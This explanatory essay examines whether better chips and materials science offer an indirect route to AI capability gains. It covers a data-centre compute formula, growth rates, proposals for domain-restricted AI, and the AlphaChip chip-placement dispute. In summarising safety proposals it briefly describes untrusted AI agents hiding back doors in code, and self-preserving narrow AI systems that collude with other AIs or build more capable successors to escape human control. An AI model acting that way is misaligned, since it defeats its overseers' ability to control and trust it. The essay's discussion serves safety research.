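# Semiconductor and hardware science as an indirect route to AI capability gains

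## How better hardware makes AI more capable

Current artificial intelligence (AI) models are programs that learn from data. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model predicts its training data well. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and running the finished model adds to it. Nearly all of this arithmetic happens on specialised chips in large data centres. Researchers can get a better model by improving the learning methods, or by keeping the same methods and improving the machines and their supply. The second approach is the *hardware route* to more capable AI.

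Hardware research could weaken one approach to AI safety, which is to build a *domain-restricted AI*, trained or limited to work only in chosen subjects, here physics, materials and engineering. The system would lack *machine learning knowledge*, the knowledge of how people build, train and run AI models, in the hope that it could do valuable science without helping anyone make stronger AI. But because chips are products of physics and materials science, a system with no concept of a neural network might still find a transistor that wastes less energy. Every model trained on the resulting chips would benefit, by an amount that depends on how hardware turns into capability.

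### Why more compute helps

*Compute* is the amount of calculation available to train or run AI models. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that training a recent frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, took around 10^26 FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, that would take about 400 million years. AI companies use several times as much compute on experiments and unreleased models as on final training runs.

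More compute helps because a model with more adjustable numbers, trained on more data, usually predicts better, and both require more FLOP. The standard measure is *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that vary only the compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes one such set of runs, at scales between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP. Loss fell as compute rose, both for the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and for the older LSTM. Those runs are tiny by current standards, and the evidence at full scale is observational. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and attributes most of the progress to scale.

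Newer data complicate this. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of the company's base models, meaning models fresh from *pretraining*, the long first stage of learning to predict a very large body of data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to these figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. (The sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is partly an artefact of measurement.)

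Models can become much more capable even when pretraining barely improves. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI's models still became far more capable in those years through *post-training* (further training on tasks and feedback) and through reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Ivanov found something similar for models with downloadable weights in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. With base-model loss held constant, their scores on a broad capability index still rose about half as fast as the best such models improved overall.

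Compute still has a strong effect on capability, because post-training and written reasoning use it too, but other factors also matter. The loss data do not show how much compute went into each model, so they cannot be used to distinguish gains from better hardware from gains from better methods. Ho also observes that capabilities rose in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause.

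### The compute formula

The compute that a data centre delivers is a product of a few physical quantities:

**C = (P / PUE) × E × u × t**

- **C** is compute, in FLOP.
- **P** is site power, the electricity that the whole data centre draws, in watts.
- **PUE**, power usage effectiveness, is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and electrical losses add 20%.
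- **E** is the peak number of FLOP that the servers can perform per joule of energy. A watt is a joule per second, so this equals peak FLOP/s per watt.
- **u** is utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips achieve on real work.
- **t** is time, in seconds.

For example, a 100 MW site with a PUE of 1.2 can supply 100 / 1.2 = 83 MW to its computers. At E = 0.7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, they could reach 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, roughly what 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. At 40% utilisation (u = 0.4), they achieve 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) comes to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, the largest training run for which it lists a figure.

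Chip specifications overstate E because they count only the power used by the chip itself. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the H100 at up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt in 16-bit arithmetic. From the specifications of a newer Nvidia system, Epoch AI estimates that other parts inside the server multiply the power by 1.53, and that switches and management computers multiply it again by 1.14. Applied to the H100, those factors reduce E to 0.8 × 10^12, which the example rounds down slightly. The same analysis puts PUE at 1.4 when a site runs at full load, which would cut the result to 1.7 × 10^26. The utilisation of 0.4 is an assumption, though a common one for large training runs.

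Because the terms multiply, a 10% gain in E or u yields 10% more compute, but some terms have less room to improve than others. PUE cannot fall below 1, so perfect cooling and lossless power conversion would increase compute in the example by only 20%. Utilisation cannot exceed 1, so raising it could multiply compute in the example by at most 2.5. The limit on time is less strict. Epoch AI argues on economic grounds that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027. P and E can increase much further before reaching a limit.

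### From materials to the power supply

Hardware is built in layers, each of which depends on the one below, and a discovery in any layer changes a specific term in the formula.

The bottom layer is **materials**, which include silicon, the insulators and metals that a factory deposits on it, and possible replacements for them. They determine how easily current flows where engineers want it and how much leaks elsewhere. Factories use these materials to make **transistors**, the electrically controlled switches that do all the chip's logic. Each switching event uses energy in proportion to the square of the voltage, so a material that let transistors work at 10% lower voltage would cut switching energy by 19%. If switching were the only use of energy, E would rise by 23%.

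**Wiring**, or *interconnect*, joins the transistors through many layers of fine metal lines. (Engineers also use "interconnect" for links between chips.) Narrower lines resist current more, so as chips shrink, moving signals accounts for a growing share of the energy and delay. Better conductors or insulators raise E.

**Lithography** uses light to print the patterns for transistors and wires. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them. Finer patterns raise E because smaller transistors and shorter wires need less energy per operation. Lithography can also raise P when chips are scarce. A data centre draws only as much power as its installed machines can use, so a factory that prints more wafers an hour or spoils fewer of them lets data centres use power capacity that would otherwise go unused.

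In **circuit design**, engineers decide what the transistors compute. An *accelerator*, a chip built for the calculations that AI models need, uses most of its area for multiplying and adding. Lower precision, which means using fewer bits for each number, has been a large source of gains. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. Common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so little of that gain remains. In **chip layout**, engineers decide where each block of circuitry goes. A good layout shortens the wires, which raises E, and may shrink the chip, so that more fit on a wafer.

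**Memory and links between chips** mostly affect utilisation (u). Arithmetic units sit idle until data reach them, and a large model spreads over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. Memory speed, rather than arithmetic, often limits how fast a finished model runs, so peak FLOP/s can understate progress. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) uses an index that includes memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. In the formula, the difference appears as higher utilisation. Memory can also limit how many chips are made. Epoch AI judged high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive part of an AI chip, to be perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025.

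The **data centre** houses and cools this hardware, and PUE measures its efficiency. Only about 40% of the electricity reaches the AI chips, but much of the rest goes to other parts of the servers and is already included in E. The last component is the **power supply**, which sets the upper limit on P. Grid connections are slow, so some companies generate their own power. Ostrovsky notes that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW site online in 122 days.

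### How fast each part grows

Total compute can rise because each chip does more, because there are more chips, or both. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Venkat Somala and Josh You estimate that shipments of Google's TPU accelerators rose by 65% in a recent quarter, to roughly 800,000 chips, while the compute shipped doubled. The average chip was therefore about a fifth more powerful.

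Better algorithms get more capability from the same FLOP. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores far above GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with the same training compute. *Effective compute* combines hardware and algorithmic progress by multiplying compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Better hardware increases only the compute. If a new method needs only a third of the FLOP to reach a given level, a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP that uses it has an effective compute of 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

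Most of the rates below come from Epoch AI's dashboard and chip overview. The figure for total capacity comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of leading chips | about 1.4× | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | Epoch AI |
| Compute of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | Epoch AI |
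| Total AI computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3× | Emberson |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | about 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | Ho |

The figure of 40% a year for energy efficiency may be slightly high. The chip overview that gives it also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which works out at 29% a year. The largest data centres provide a rough check. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months, and its *AI energy use* finds that the record for power doubles every ten. Compute therefore grows 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, which implies that efficiency grows about 1.4-fold. By this estimate, around 70% of the growth in compute (on a logarithmic scale) came from running more machines.

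Training runs show a similar split. Epoch AI found that since 2018, chip speed has grown 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips per run 1.69-fold, and the length of runs 1.53-fold. Chip speed is the closest of the three to what hardware science contributes, though it differs from E because newer chips also draw more power. It accounts for only about a quarter of the total growth. If AI doubled the pace of chip improvement, so that two years' progress took one, training compute would grow about 5.9-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold, not counting any further gains from stronger models speeding up chip research. A single 10% gain in E has a much smaller effect, equal to about three weeks of ordinary growth when training compute grows fivefold a year.

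The algorithmic figure is the least certain in the table. Ho calls it a best guess, and the published estimates he collected for pretraining range from 1.1× to 300× a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the cost of running open models by about 3× a year, after dividing out the fall in hardware prices. Some of the measured algorithmic progress may also depend on hardware. In experiments Ho describes, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds at larger scales, which nobody has tested directly, developers need more computing power to get the full gain from a better algorithm.

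## Three views on restricting an AI to physics and materials

Three proposals from AI safety research come close to a domain-restricted AI, though none specifically withholds machine learning knowledge. Two would keep an AI ignorant of people, and one would build an AI without goals. The proposals contain little about chips, so arguments about the hardware route have to build on more general remarks about how one AI system might lead to another.

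### What the proposals restrict

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, ask safety researchers to put more work into AI that contains no model of human preferences or behaviour, mainly because people could check its work more independently. Suppose developers want an AI to design a transit system for a new city, and first test it on invented cities. If the AI knows what people tend to approve of, it may produce a design that looks good to them but doesn't work. If it knows about transit but not about people, a design that looks good is better evidence that the AI has solved the problem. Kumar and Garrabrant add that bugs are more dangerous in a system that understands people, because it is closer to being able to manipulate them.

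They ask what use a system without human models would be and, if it solved atomically precise manufacturing (building products atom by atom), how anyone would turn that into a better future. They do not discuss hardware or the building of later AI, but one likely use of such manufacturing is making better computers. Hardware also suits their argument about checking, since engineers can measure a chip's energy use without relying on anyone's approval.

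*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a design called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They would also inspect the model's internal workings with transparency tools to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. The hope is that a model with little knowledge of people will be worse at tricking them. Hubinger doubts that this is enough, because a model that reasons only about its permitted subjects could still create other models that reason about other subjects.

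The STEM AI design does not exclude machine learning, which is a mixture of mathematics and engineering. A domain-restricted AI without machine learning knowledge is therefore stricter than STEM AI in that respect, but it is looser in that it could know a good deal about people.

Hubinger addresses later AI more directly than Kumar and Garrabrant do. Hubinger argues that STEM AI could not help with *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, because its safety depends on never modelling humans. Yet the technology it produced could make advanced AI much easier to build without making that AI any more likely to be aligned. Hubinger's examples of STEM problems are protein folding and nanotechnology, but the warning applies at least as well to better chips. Hubinger suggests steering STEM AI towards technologies that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain simulation,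 but is unsure whether that would work.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, restrict agency instead of subject matter. Their "Scientist AI" could cover any subject, including people. It has a world model, which proposes theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Their design limits the system's actions to reporting probabilities and aims to remove its goals. The project continues at the nonprofit LawZero, whose *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a mathematical framework for a system that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own.

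Bengio and colleagues list AI research among the three main uses of Scientist AI. They want it to help people find out whether it is possible to build a safe superintelligent agent, one that surpasses human abilities, and if so, how. They would rather ask a system without goals than an untrusted agent, which might hide back doors in the code it proposed.

They also describe narrow versions, which come closest to a domain-restricted AI. A general Scientist AI would generate training data for a specialised system that knew only the relevant areas of science. If those areas left out skills such as persuasion and hacking, the authors think the specialised system could not escape human control by itself. But if it is an agent that tries to preserve itself, they think it might cooperate with other AI systems that have the skills it lacks, or find a way to create more capable versions of itself.

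Bengio and colleagues discuss hardware because a rogue AI would depend on human industry for energy and machines until robots were as dexterous and common as people, but their argument about compute matters more for the hardware route. They expect the risk from AI agents to grow with the compute that developers devote to them, but expect a Scientist AI to become more accurate and safer with more compute. If they are right, a better chip could increase or reduce risk, depending on whether its buyers use it for agents or for a Scientist AI.

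### Who gains from better hardware

A restricted AI that improves hardware could make AI more capable in three ways, and the proposals do not always separate them:

- **Self-improvement:** the restricted system becomes more capable.
- **A stronger successor:** its developers use the better hardware to train a new system.
- **Spillover:** other developers' unrestricted systems gain.

If a restricted AI discovered the previous section's hypothetical material, which lets transistors work at 10% lower voltage and raises E, the FLOP per joule, by 23%, the discovery would change nothing inside the AI. Once people had built the new chips and the AI's owners had installed them, the owners could run more copies of it or let it work longer on each problem, using up to 23% more calculation for the same power. That gain is real but modest. Withholding machine learning knowledge does the most to prevent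 self-improvement, because the system then does not know how to retrain itself.

The restriction does much less to prevent a stronger successor, because the developers still have the knowledge they kept from the AI. They can train the next version with 23% more compute and decide whether to restrict that version too. If they do, the result is a better physics AI, which may find further improvements in chips. Nobody in this loop needs to build a system that understands its own workings. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, makes a related point. It argues that the most direct path to an *intelligence explosion*, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI capabilities, runs through automated research and development, and that agents which transform themselves have no natural role in it.

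Spillover is the hardest outcome to control. If the developers own a tenth of the world's AI compute and everyone upgrades at the same rate, nine tenths of the extra compute goes to other people. The developers can choose how to train their own successor, but once a chip maker sells the improved chips, the developers have no say in what the buyers train. Hubinger's warning about technology that makes advanced AI easier to build covers this case. Bengio and colleagues warn about narrow systems that create better versions of themselves, but measures against such self-improvement may do nothing about spillover.

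### The open-route view

On the first view, withholding machine learning knowledge hardly matters, because the people who use the AI's results already have it:

1. An AI without machine learning knowledge can find materials, processes and designs that increase the compute a data centre delivers.
2. Chip makers and data centre operators can use these results, since they need only see that something saves energy, costs less or works faster.
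3. AI developers buy the improved hardware, and they know how to train and run models on it.
4. With learning algorithms unchanged, more compute produces more capable models.
5. Therefore the hardware route stays open.

The AI does not need to know how to turn compute into capability, as long as someone does. The chip industry already divides its labour this way. An engineer can improve the light source in a lithography machine without knowing what a transformer model is.

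Hubinger holds a general version of the conclusion, that technology from a STEM AI could make advanced AI easier to build. Nobody seems to have made the full argument for chips specifically. The premises above combine Hubinger's warning with ordinary facts about how AI companies get their hardware.

Premises 2 and 3 are hard to dispute because they describe what companies do now. Premise 4 has good experimental support at small scale and weaker, observational support at large scale. Most of the doubt is about premise 1 and the size of the gains. The argument is equally valid whether the AI's discoveries add 1% to the world's compute or multiply it by ten, so on its own it shows only that AI capabilities would benefit to some degree.

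Restricting an AI to physics and materials may be worthwhile even though it leaves the hardware route open. An unrestricted AI could do the same materials work and also improve learning algorithms. If algorithms account for most of AI progress, a developer who withholds machine learning knowledge from the AI may prevent most of the acceleration.

### The slow-route view

Someone can accept all of that and still think the restriction improves safety, because hardware gains arrive in a less dangerous way than software gains. Part of the case comes from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*. They analyse three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development: better software, better chip technology, and greater chip production. They expect a software-only explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and a "full-stack"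 explosion, which also draws on chip technology and production, to spread it across many countries and industries.

Davidson and colleagues are writing about AI in general, so the argument for a domain-restricted AI has to be assembled from their work and from facts about the industry:

1. Without machine learning knowledge, an AI cannot directly speed up the software loop.
2. Discoveries about hardware take effect only when companies build or refit factories, chips and data centres, which takes longer than changing a program.
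3. Factories and large data centres are hard to hide and depend on a few suppliers, so governments and competitors can see what is coming.
4. Chip makers sell to many customers, so no developer gains a sudden lead.
5. Slow, visible and widely shared gains leave people more time to make AI safe.
6. Therefore the restriction improves safety even though the route stays open.

The growth rates in the previous section give a rough idea of how much premise 1 matters. Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Combined with 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute, that makes effective compute grow 42-fold a year. Chip speed accounts for about 9% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

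Suppose a restricted AI doubled the pace of chip improvement. Effective compute would grow 59-fold a year, and a thousandfold gain would take about 20 months instead of 22. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the low end of Ho's range, the same gain would take about 34 months instead of 39. The hardware route therefore matters more if algorithmic progress is slow. These figures overstate the effect of faster chips by treating them as available at once. They also leave out any increase in the number of chips, which research on manufacturing and energy could cause.

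Premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Whether the gains are shared depends on the kind of discovery and who owns it. A better lithography machine reaches every factory that can buy one, but a company that designs its own accelerators, as Google does, can keep a better design to itself.

Even when everyone shares the gains, the effect on safety is mixed. Davidson and colleagues focus on the distribution of power, and sharing better chips widely does make it less likely that one company dominates. But it also gives those chips to the least careful developers. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries already pushes developers to accept more risk. A shared improvement in chips leaves the competitors in the same relative positions, but each reaches a dangerous level of capability sooner.

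Premise 2 also has exceptions. Some changes to the power supply take months rather than years, as xAI's gas turbines showed. The delays differ greatly between layers of the hardware, and their importance depends largely on how long they are compared with the overall pace of AI progress.

A larger difficulty is that one developer's restraint does not slow the software loop elsewhere. If other developers use unrestricted AI to improve learning algorithms, better chips multiply the effect of those algorithms. The careful developer then gives up the benefits of an unrestricted system and supplies its competitors with better hardware. The comparison of 20 months with 22 assumes that algorithms improve at the usual rate whatever the restricted AI does. The restriction would slow AI progress only if most leading developers adopted it, or if the one that did had the AI that would otherwise have contributed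 most to better algorithms.

Hubinger suggests that even a single developer could benefit, because discoveries in science and engineering could be valuable enough to give it a decisive lead and to fund work on aligning other forms of AI. That funding would help most if it came from, say, new medicines rather than from selling faster chips to competitors.

### The closed-route view

It is also possible to deny that a restricted AI would help very much with AI hardware at all. The reason would be that the best chips owe their performance to knowledge of the models they run:

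1. The largest gains in AI hardware come from fitting chips to the calculations that AI models perform.
2. To find a good fit, designers must know how models behave, such as how much rounding error they tolerate and how they move data between memory and processors.
3. A restricted AI does not have this knowledge and cannot work it out from physics.
4. The improvements it could still find, in general materials and transistors, are too small or too slow to change AI progress much.
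5. Therefore withholding machine learning knowledge largely closes the hardware route.

No one appears to have made this argument in full about a domain-restricted AI. It combines the history of accelerators with a general doubt about what a system deliberately kept ignorant could do. Hubinger expresses a form of that doubt, calling STEM AI's narrow usefulness perhaps one of its biggest problems.

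The best evidence for premises 1 and 2 is the move to lower precision. Going from 32 bits to 4 makes a chip about eight times as fast, as much as chip speed ordinarily improves in six years. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so a physicist would have no reason to build a powerful computer around it without knowing that neural networks still work after such heavy rounding.

But the AI does not need to have that idea, because a human designer can ask it for a circuit that multiplies large grids of 4-bit numbers with as little energy as possible, without mentioning neural networks. An AI that knows only physics and engineering can work on that request. Premise 3 is true, but it does not support the argument's conclusion unless people also keep such specifications away from the AI.

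Specifications can also weaken the restriction. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that even abstract tasks reveal a little about the people who set them. Their concern is what an AI learns about humans, but the same should apply to machine learning. An AI that received hundreds of requests for low-precision multiplication, fast memory and fast links between chips could infer a lot about the programs the chips were meant to run. Developers would have to choose between getting less help with accelerators and letting the AI learn about machine learning indirectly.

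Premise 4 is also less secure than the history makes it look. Little is left to gain from lower precision, so future improvements will have to come from elsewhere, possibly from better wiring, memory or transistors. New kinds of models may allow further gains from fitting chips to their calculations, but nobody can predict the size of those gains from past ones.

The closed-route view is more convincing if the AI is kept ignorant of more than machine learning. To design a faster processor, an AI would need to know in detail how current factories work, which tools and materials are available, and what programs the processor has to run. A model trained purely on abstract problems, as in Hubinger's STEM AI, might have none of this knowledge. People could still give it isolated mathematical problems from a chip project, but it could not run the project. A system that lacked only machine learning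 knowledge would know about factories and tools, and could do far more. Developers can close more of the hardware route by withholding more knowledge, but this makes the AI less useful for other work that involves real industry, including medicine and clean energy.

### The facts in dispute

The open-route view is right that a route exists, because human engineers who know nothing about machine learning already improve the hardware that AI runs on. The disagreement is about how much a restricted AI would add.

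One source of evidence is the record so far of AI systems' work on chip layouts, circuits, materials, manufacturing and cooling. If companies have put the results into use and the compute formula shows large gains, the closed-route view is hard to defend. If the gains are a few per cent, or the results have not been used outside the laboratory, premise 1 of the open-route view has little support yet, though more capable systems may do better.

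The record also has to show where any machine learning knowledge came from. A successful AI tool might have used such knowledge itself, people might have supplied it in a specification, or the task might have needed none. Only the first case supports the closed-route view. The cases are easy to confuse because engineers use machine learning to build most of these tools. For example, a neural network that predicts crystal properties is built with machine learning but contains no knowledge of machine learning.

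The slow-route view depends more on timing. Training compute grows several-fold each year, so a one-off improvement of 23% is soon small by comparison. A series of improvements could matter much more if each made the next one easier to find. That depends on how long each round of building takes, whether the owner of a discovery sells it or keeps it, and the returns to research, meaning how many times a technology's performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

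Finally, developers might not need to rely on the AI's ignorance if they could recognise and withhold results that would increase compute. This looks easier for some layers than others. A circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers has an obvious use in AI, but a transistor that wastes less energy would improve phones, cars and accelerators, and its discoverers may not have had any of these uses in mind.

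## Reinforcement learning for chip placement and the dispute over it

Since 2020 Google has used an AI system to lay out parts of its AI accelerators, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Google's researchers describe the layouts as superhuman. Specialists in chip design software reply that older programs produce better layouts in much less time. If the specialists are right, AI has added little to Google's chips at this step, because an older program could have done the same work.

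### The placement problem

A chip design reaches the layout stage as a *netlist*, which lists the chip's components and its *nets*, the groups of pins that wires must connect. Most components are *standard cells*, tiny logic gates that number in the millions. The others are *macros*, mostly memories, each far larger than a gate. Engineers divide a modern chip into dozens of blocks and lay out each one separately. A block can contain a few hundred macros, and *macro placement* means deciding where they go.

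A good placement keeps wires short and leaves enough room for the standard cells and the wires themselves. Nobody can try every option, because 100 macros on a 30-by-30 grid have 900^100 (about 10^295) arrangements, counting those that overlap. Properly checking even one layout can take a commercial design tool many hours, because it has to work out the layout's power, speed and area.

Placement programs therefore rely on quick estimates, above all *half-perimeter wirelength* (HPWL). For each net, the program finds the smallest rectangle that contains all the pins and adds its width to its height:

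**HPWL = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)**

A net with four pins at (1, 2), (3, 7), (6, 4) and (4, 3) has x-coordinates from 1 to 6 and y-coordinates from 2 to 7, so its half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) is 5 + 5 = 10. If the macro that holds the second pin moves down and puts the pin at (3, 4), the y-coordinates run only from 2 to 4 and HPWL falls to 5 + 2 = 7. Moving the fourth pin within the rectangle that bounds the pins doesn't change HPWL, although the real wire might get longer. HPWL is a lower limit on the wire a net needs, and its sum over all nets tracks the real total reasonably well.

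### How Google's method works

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned placement into a game for *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in 2021, and Google named the method AlphaChip in 2024. One round of the game goes like this:

1. A partitioning program groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters. The software divides the block's surface into a grid, on average about 30 by 30.
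2. A neural network reads the netlist as a graph, in which macros and clusters are points and wires are the lines between them. It gives each point a list of numbers that reflects its size, its type and its neighbours.
3. The network places the macros one at a time, largest first, by giving every grid cell a probability. A filter rules out any cell where the macro would overlap another one or push the density above 60%.
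4. Once all the macros are down, a much older method positions the clusters. It treats wires as springs that pull connected components together, and makes overlapping components repel each other.
5. The software scores the finished layout, and the network adjusts itself so that high-scoring moves become more likely.

The score is −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion. Congestion measures how much of the available wiring space the nets would use, averaged over the most crowded tenth of the grid. Every move in a round except the last scores zero. The network needs hundreds of thousands of examples to learn well, so the score has to be a quick estimate. Google's later public code includes density in the score instead of only capping it. The main outside tests use wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion, where lower is better.

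Google's team puts the most emphasis on *pre-training*, or training on earlier chips. Older placement programs start from scratch on each new design. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained the graph network to predict the scores of 10,000 layouts of five designs, and then trained the whole system on 20 TPU blocks. The pre-trained system could lay out an unfamiliar block in under a second, and did better after a few hours of further training on that block. On Ariane, an open-source processor, the pre-trained network reached a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than an untrained one.

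### Google's own comparison

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested the method on five TPU blocks it had not been trained on. They compared its layouts with those that Google's chip designers had refined over several weeks, and with those from RePlAce, an academic program that treats components as electric charges that repel each other. A commercial tool then placed the standard cells and measured the results.

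AlphaChip's layouts used 2.3% less wire than the human ones on average, though slightly more on two of the five blocks. Its five layouts drew 13.59 watts in total, 3.8% less than the 14.12 watts of the human layouts. Most of that saving came from one block, and the other four together saved 0.9%. The slowest signal was less late in all five AlphaChip layouts, but the total lateness of all signals was worse in three. The paper classes three of RePlAce's five layouts as unusable because they broke timing or congestion limits.

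The team also tried *simulated annealing*, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout. It keeps every improvement and some changes for the worse, but fewer of these as the run goes on. The best of 128 annealing runs per block produced layouts with, on average, 14.4% more estimated wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's.

Five blocks are a small sample, and these results support "as good as human experts, with less effort" better than "superhuman". They are still impressive if AlphaChip took under six hours and the designers took weeks, as the paper suggests.

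### The critics' tests

The first challenge came in 2022 from a second group of Google employees and outside coauthors, who wrote *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*. They compared an internal version of the method with a more careful implementation of annealing on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public IBM circuits, and concluded that annealing performed better. On one IBM circuit, the reinforcement learning layout had a wirelength of 44.1, compared with 27.5 for RePlAce's. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, blames the coarse grid, which forces small macros apart and lengthens the wires between them.

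Google refused to let the group publish. An internal committee found that the experiments did not support the conclusions, according to a court declaration quoted in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). Goldie and colleagues also say they gave the committee short scripts that enabled their method to beat the stronger annealing.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, ran the main test outside Google. They rebuilt the missing parts of Google's public code and presented their first results at ISPD, a chip layout conference. Annealing and a commercial tool both beat Google's method. In late 2025 they finished a larger, peer-reviewed study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which reached the same conclusion.

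Markov cross-checked the *Nature* paper against these two studies in a meta-analysis, a later version of which appeared in Communications of the ACM as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). Some of his objections do not depend on new experiments. The *Nature* paper claimed runs of under six hours but did not count pre-training time. It described the human effort as days or weeks without saying how much of that time was spent on placement. It also reported no final power or timing figures for the annealing layouts. These are fair criticisms of the reporting, though they do not show that AlphaChip's layouts were bad.

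Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, has compared wirelengths from many placement programs over two decades. In the Communications of the ACM article *Updates Spark Uproar*, Madden gives average wirelengths over 18 chips relative to RePlAce. Annealing used 17% more wire than RePlAce, and Google's method used 35% more. Google supplied no figures of its own, so Madden used the San Diego team's runs, and the accuracy of the comparison depends on them.

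Hardly anyone in this dispute is neutral. Cheng and Kahng helped write RePlAce. Markov helped write *Stronger Baselines*, did his doctorate under Kahng, and works for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean are defending their own invention. Reproducible experiments are therefore more valuable than anyone's verdict.

### Objections and answers

Goldie and colleagues argue that the 2023 San Diego test did not run their method as described in *Nature*. Cheng and colleagues designed their second study largely to address those complaints.

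The most serious complaint was that the 2023 test left out pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compare this to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, by a version that has never been trained on a game. Cheng and colleagues reply that Google had not released its pre-training scripts at the time, and had written in its own notes that training from scratch worked as well or better. For the new study they used a network that Google released in 2024, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Pre-training helped, and the pre-trained network succeeded on two designs where training from scratch failed completely. But annealing still reached a lower cost-function value on six of nine designs and used less wire on seven. AlphaChip had less total signal lateness on six of the nine.

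The San Diego tests do not quite settle the dispute, because none of the designs they used was a TPU. Google prepares AlphaChip for each new TPU by training it on blocks from earlier ones, so the method may work better on chips that resemble its training data. Nobody outside Google can check this, because the TPU designs are confidential.

Goldie and colleagues also objected that the 2023 test had too little computing power. It used 26 processes to collect trial layouts, compared with 512 for the *Nature* paper, and eight graphics processors (GPUs) instead of 16. They pointed to training curves that had not levelled off. Cheng and colleagues raised the number of collecting processes to 256 and doubled the recommended length of training. They kept eight GPUs, as in the example in Google's public code. Some runs still failed, and two runs with identical settings on the same machine could give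 different results.

Another complaint was that the test chips used old 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, while Google works at 7 and below. The new study adds an academic 7-nanometre process and Google's own public version of Ariane at 7 nanometres. On Google's Ariane, the San Diego team's AlphaChip run scored 0.761, where lower is better. Google's published example scored 0.787, so the team was probably running the method correctly. Annealing scored 0.750 and used 14% less estimated wire than AlphaChip.

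The table averages the study's results over all nine combinations of three designs and three processes, with the pre-trained AlphaChip set to 100. The last column gives the computing power used for one design, a four-core processor called BlackParrot, counting one GPU as ten ordinary processors.

| Method | Wire after routing | Power | Processor-hours for BlackParrot (45 nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 100 | 100 | 21,507 |
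| Simulated annealing | 91 | 99 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 91 | 99 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 80 | 97 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 91 | 98 | none (under 12 hours of work) |

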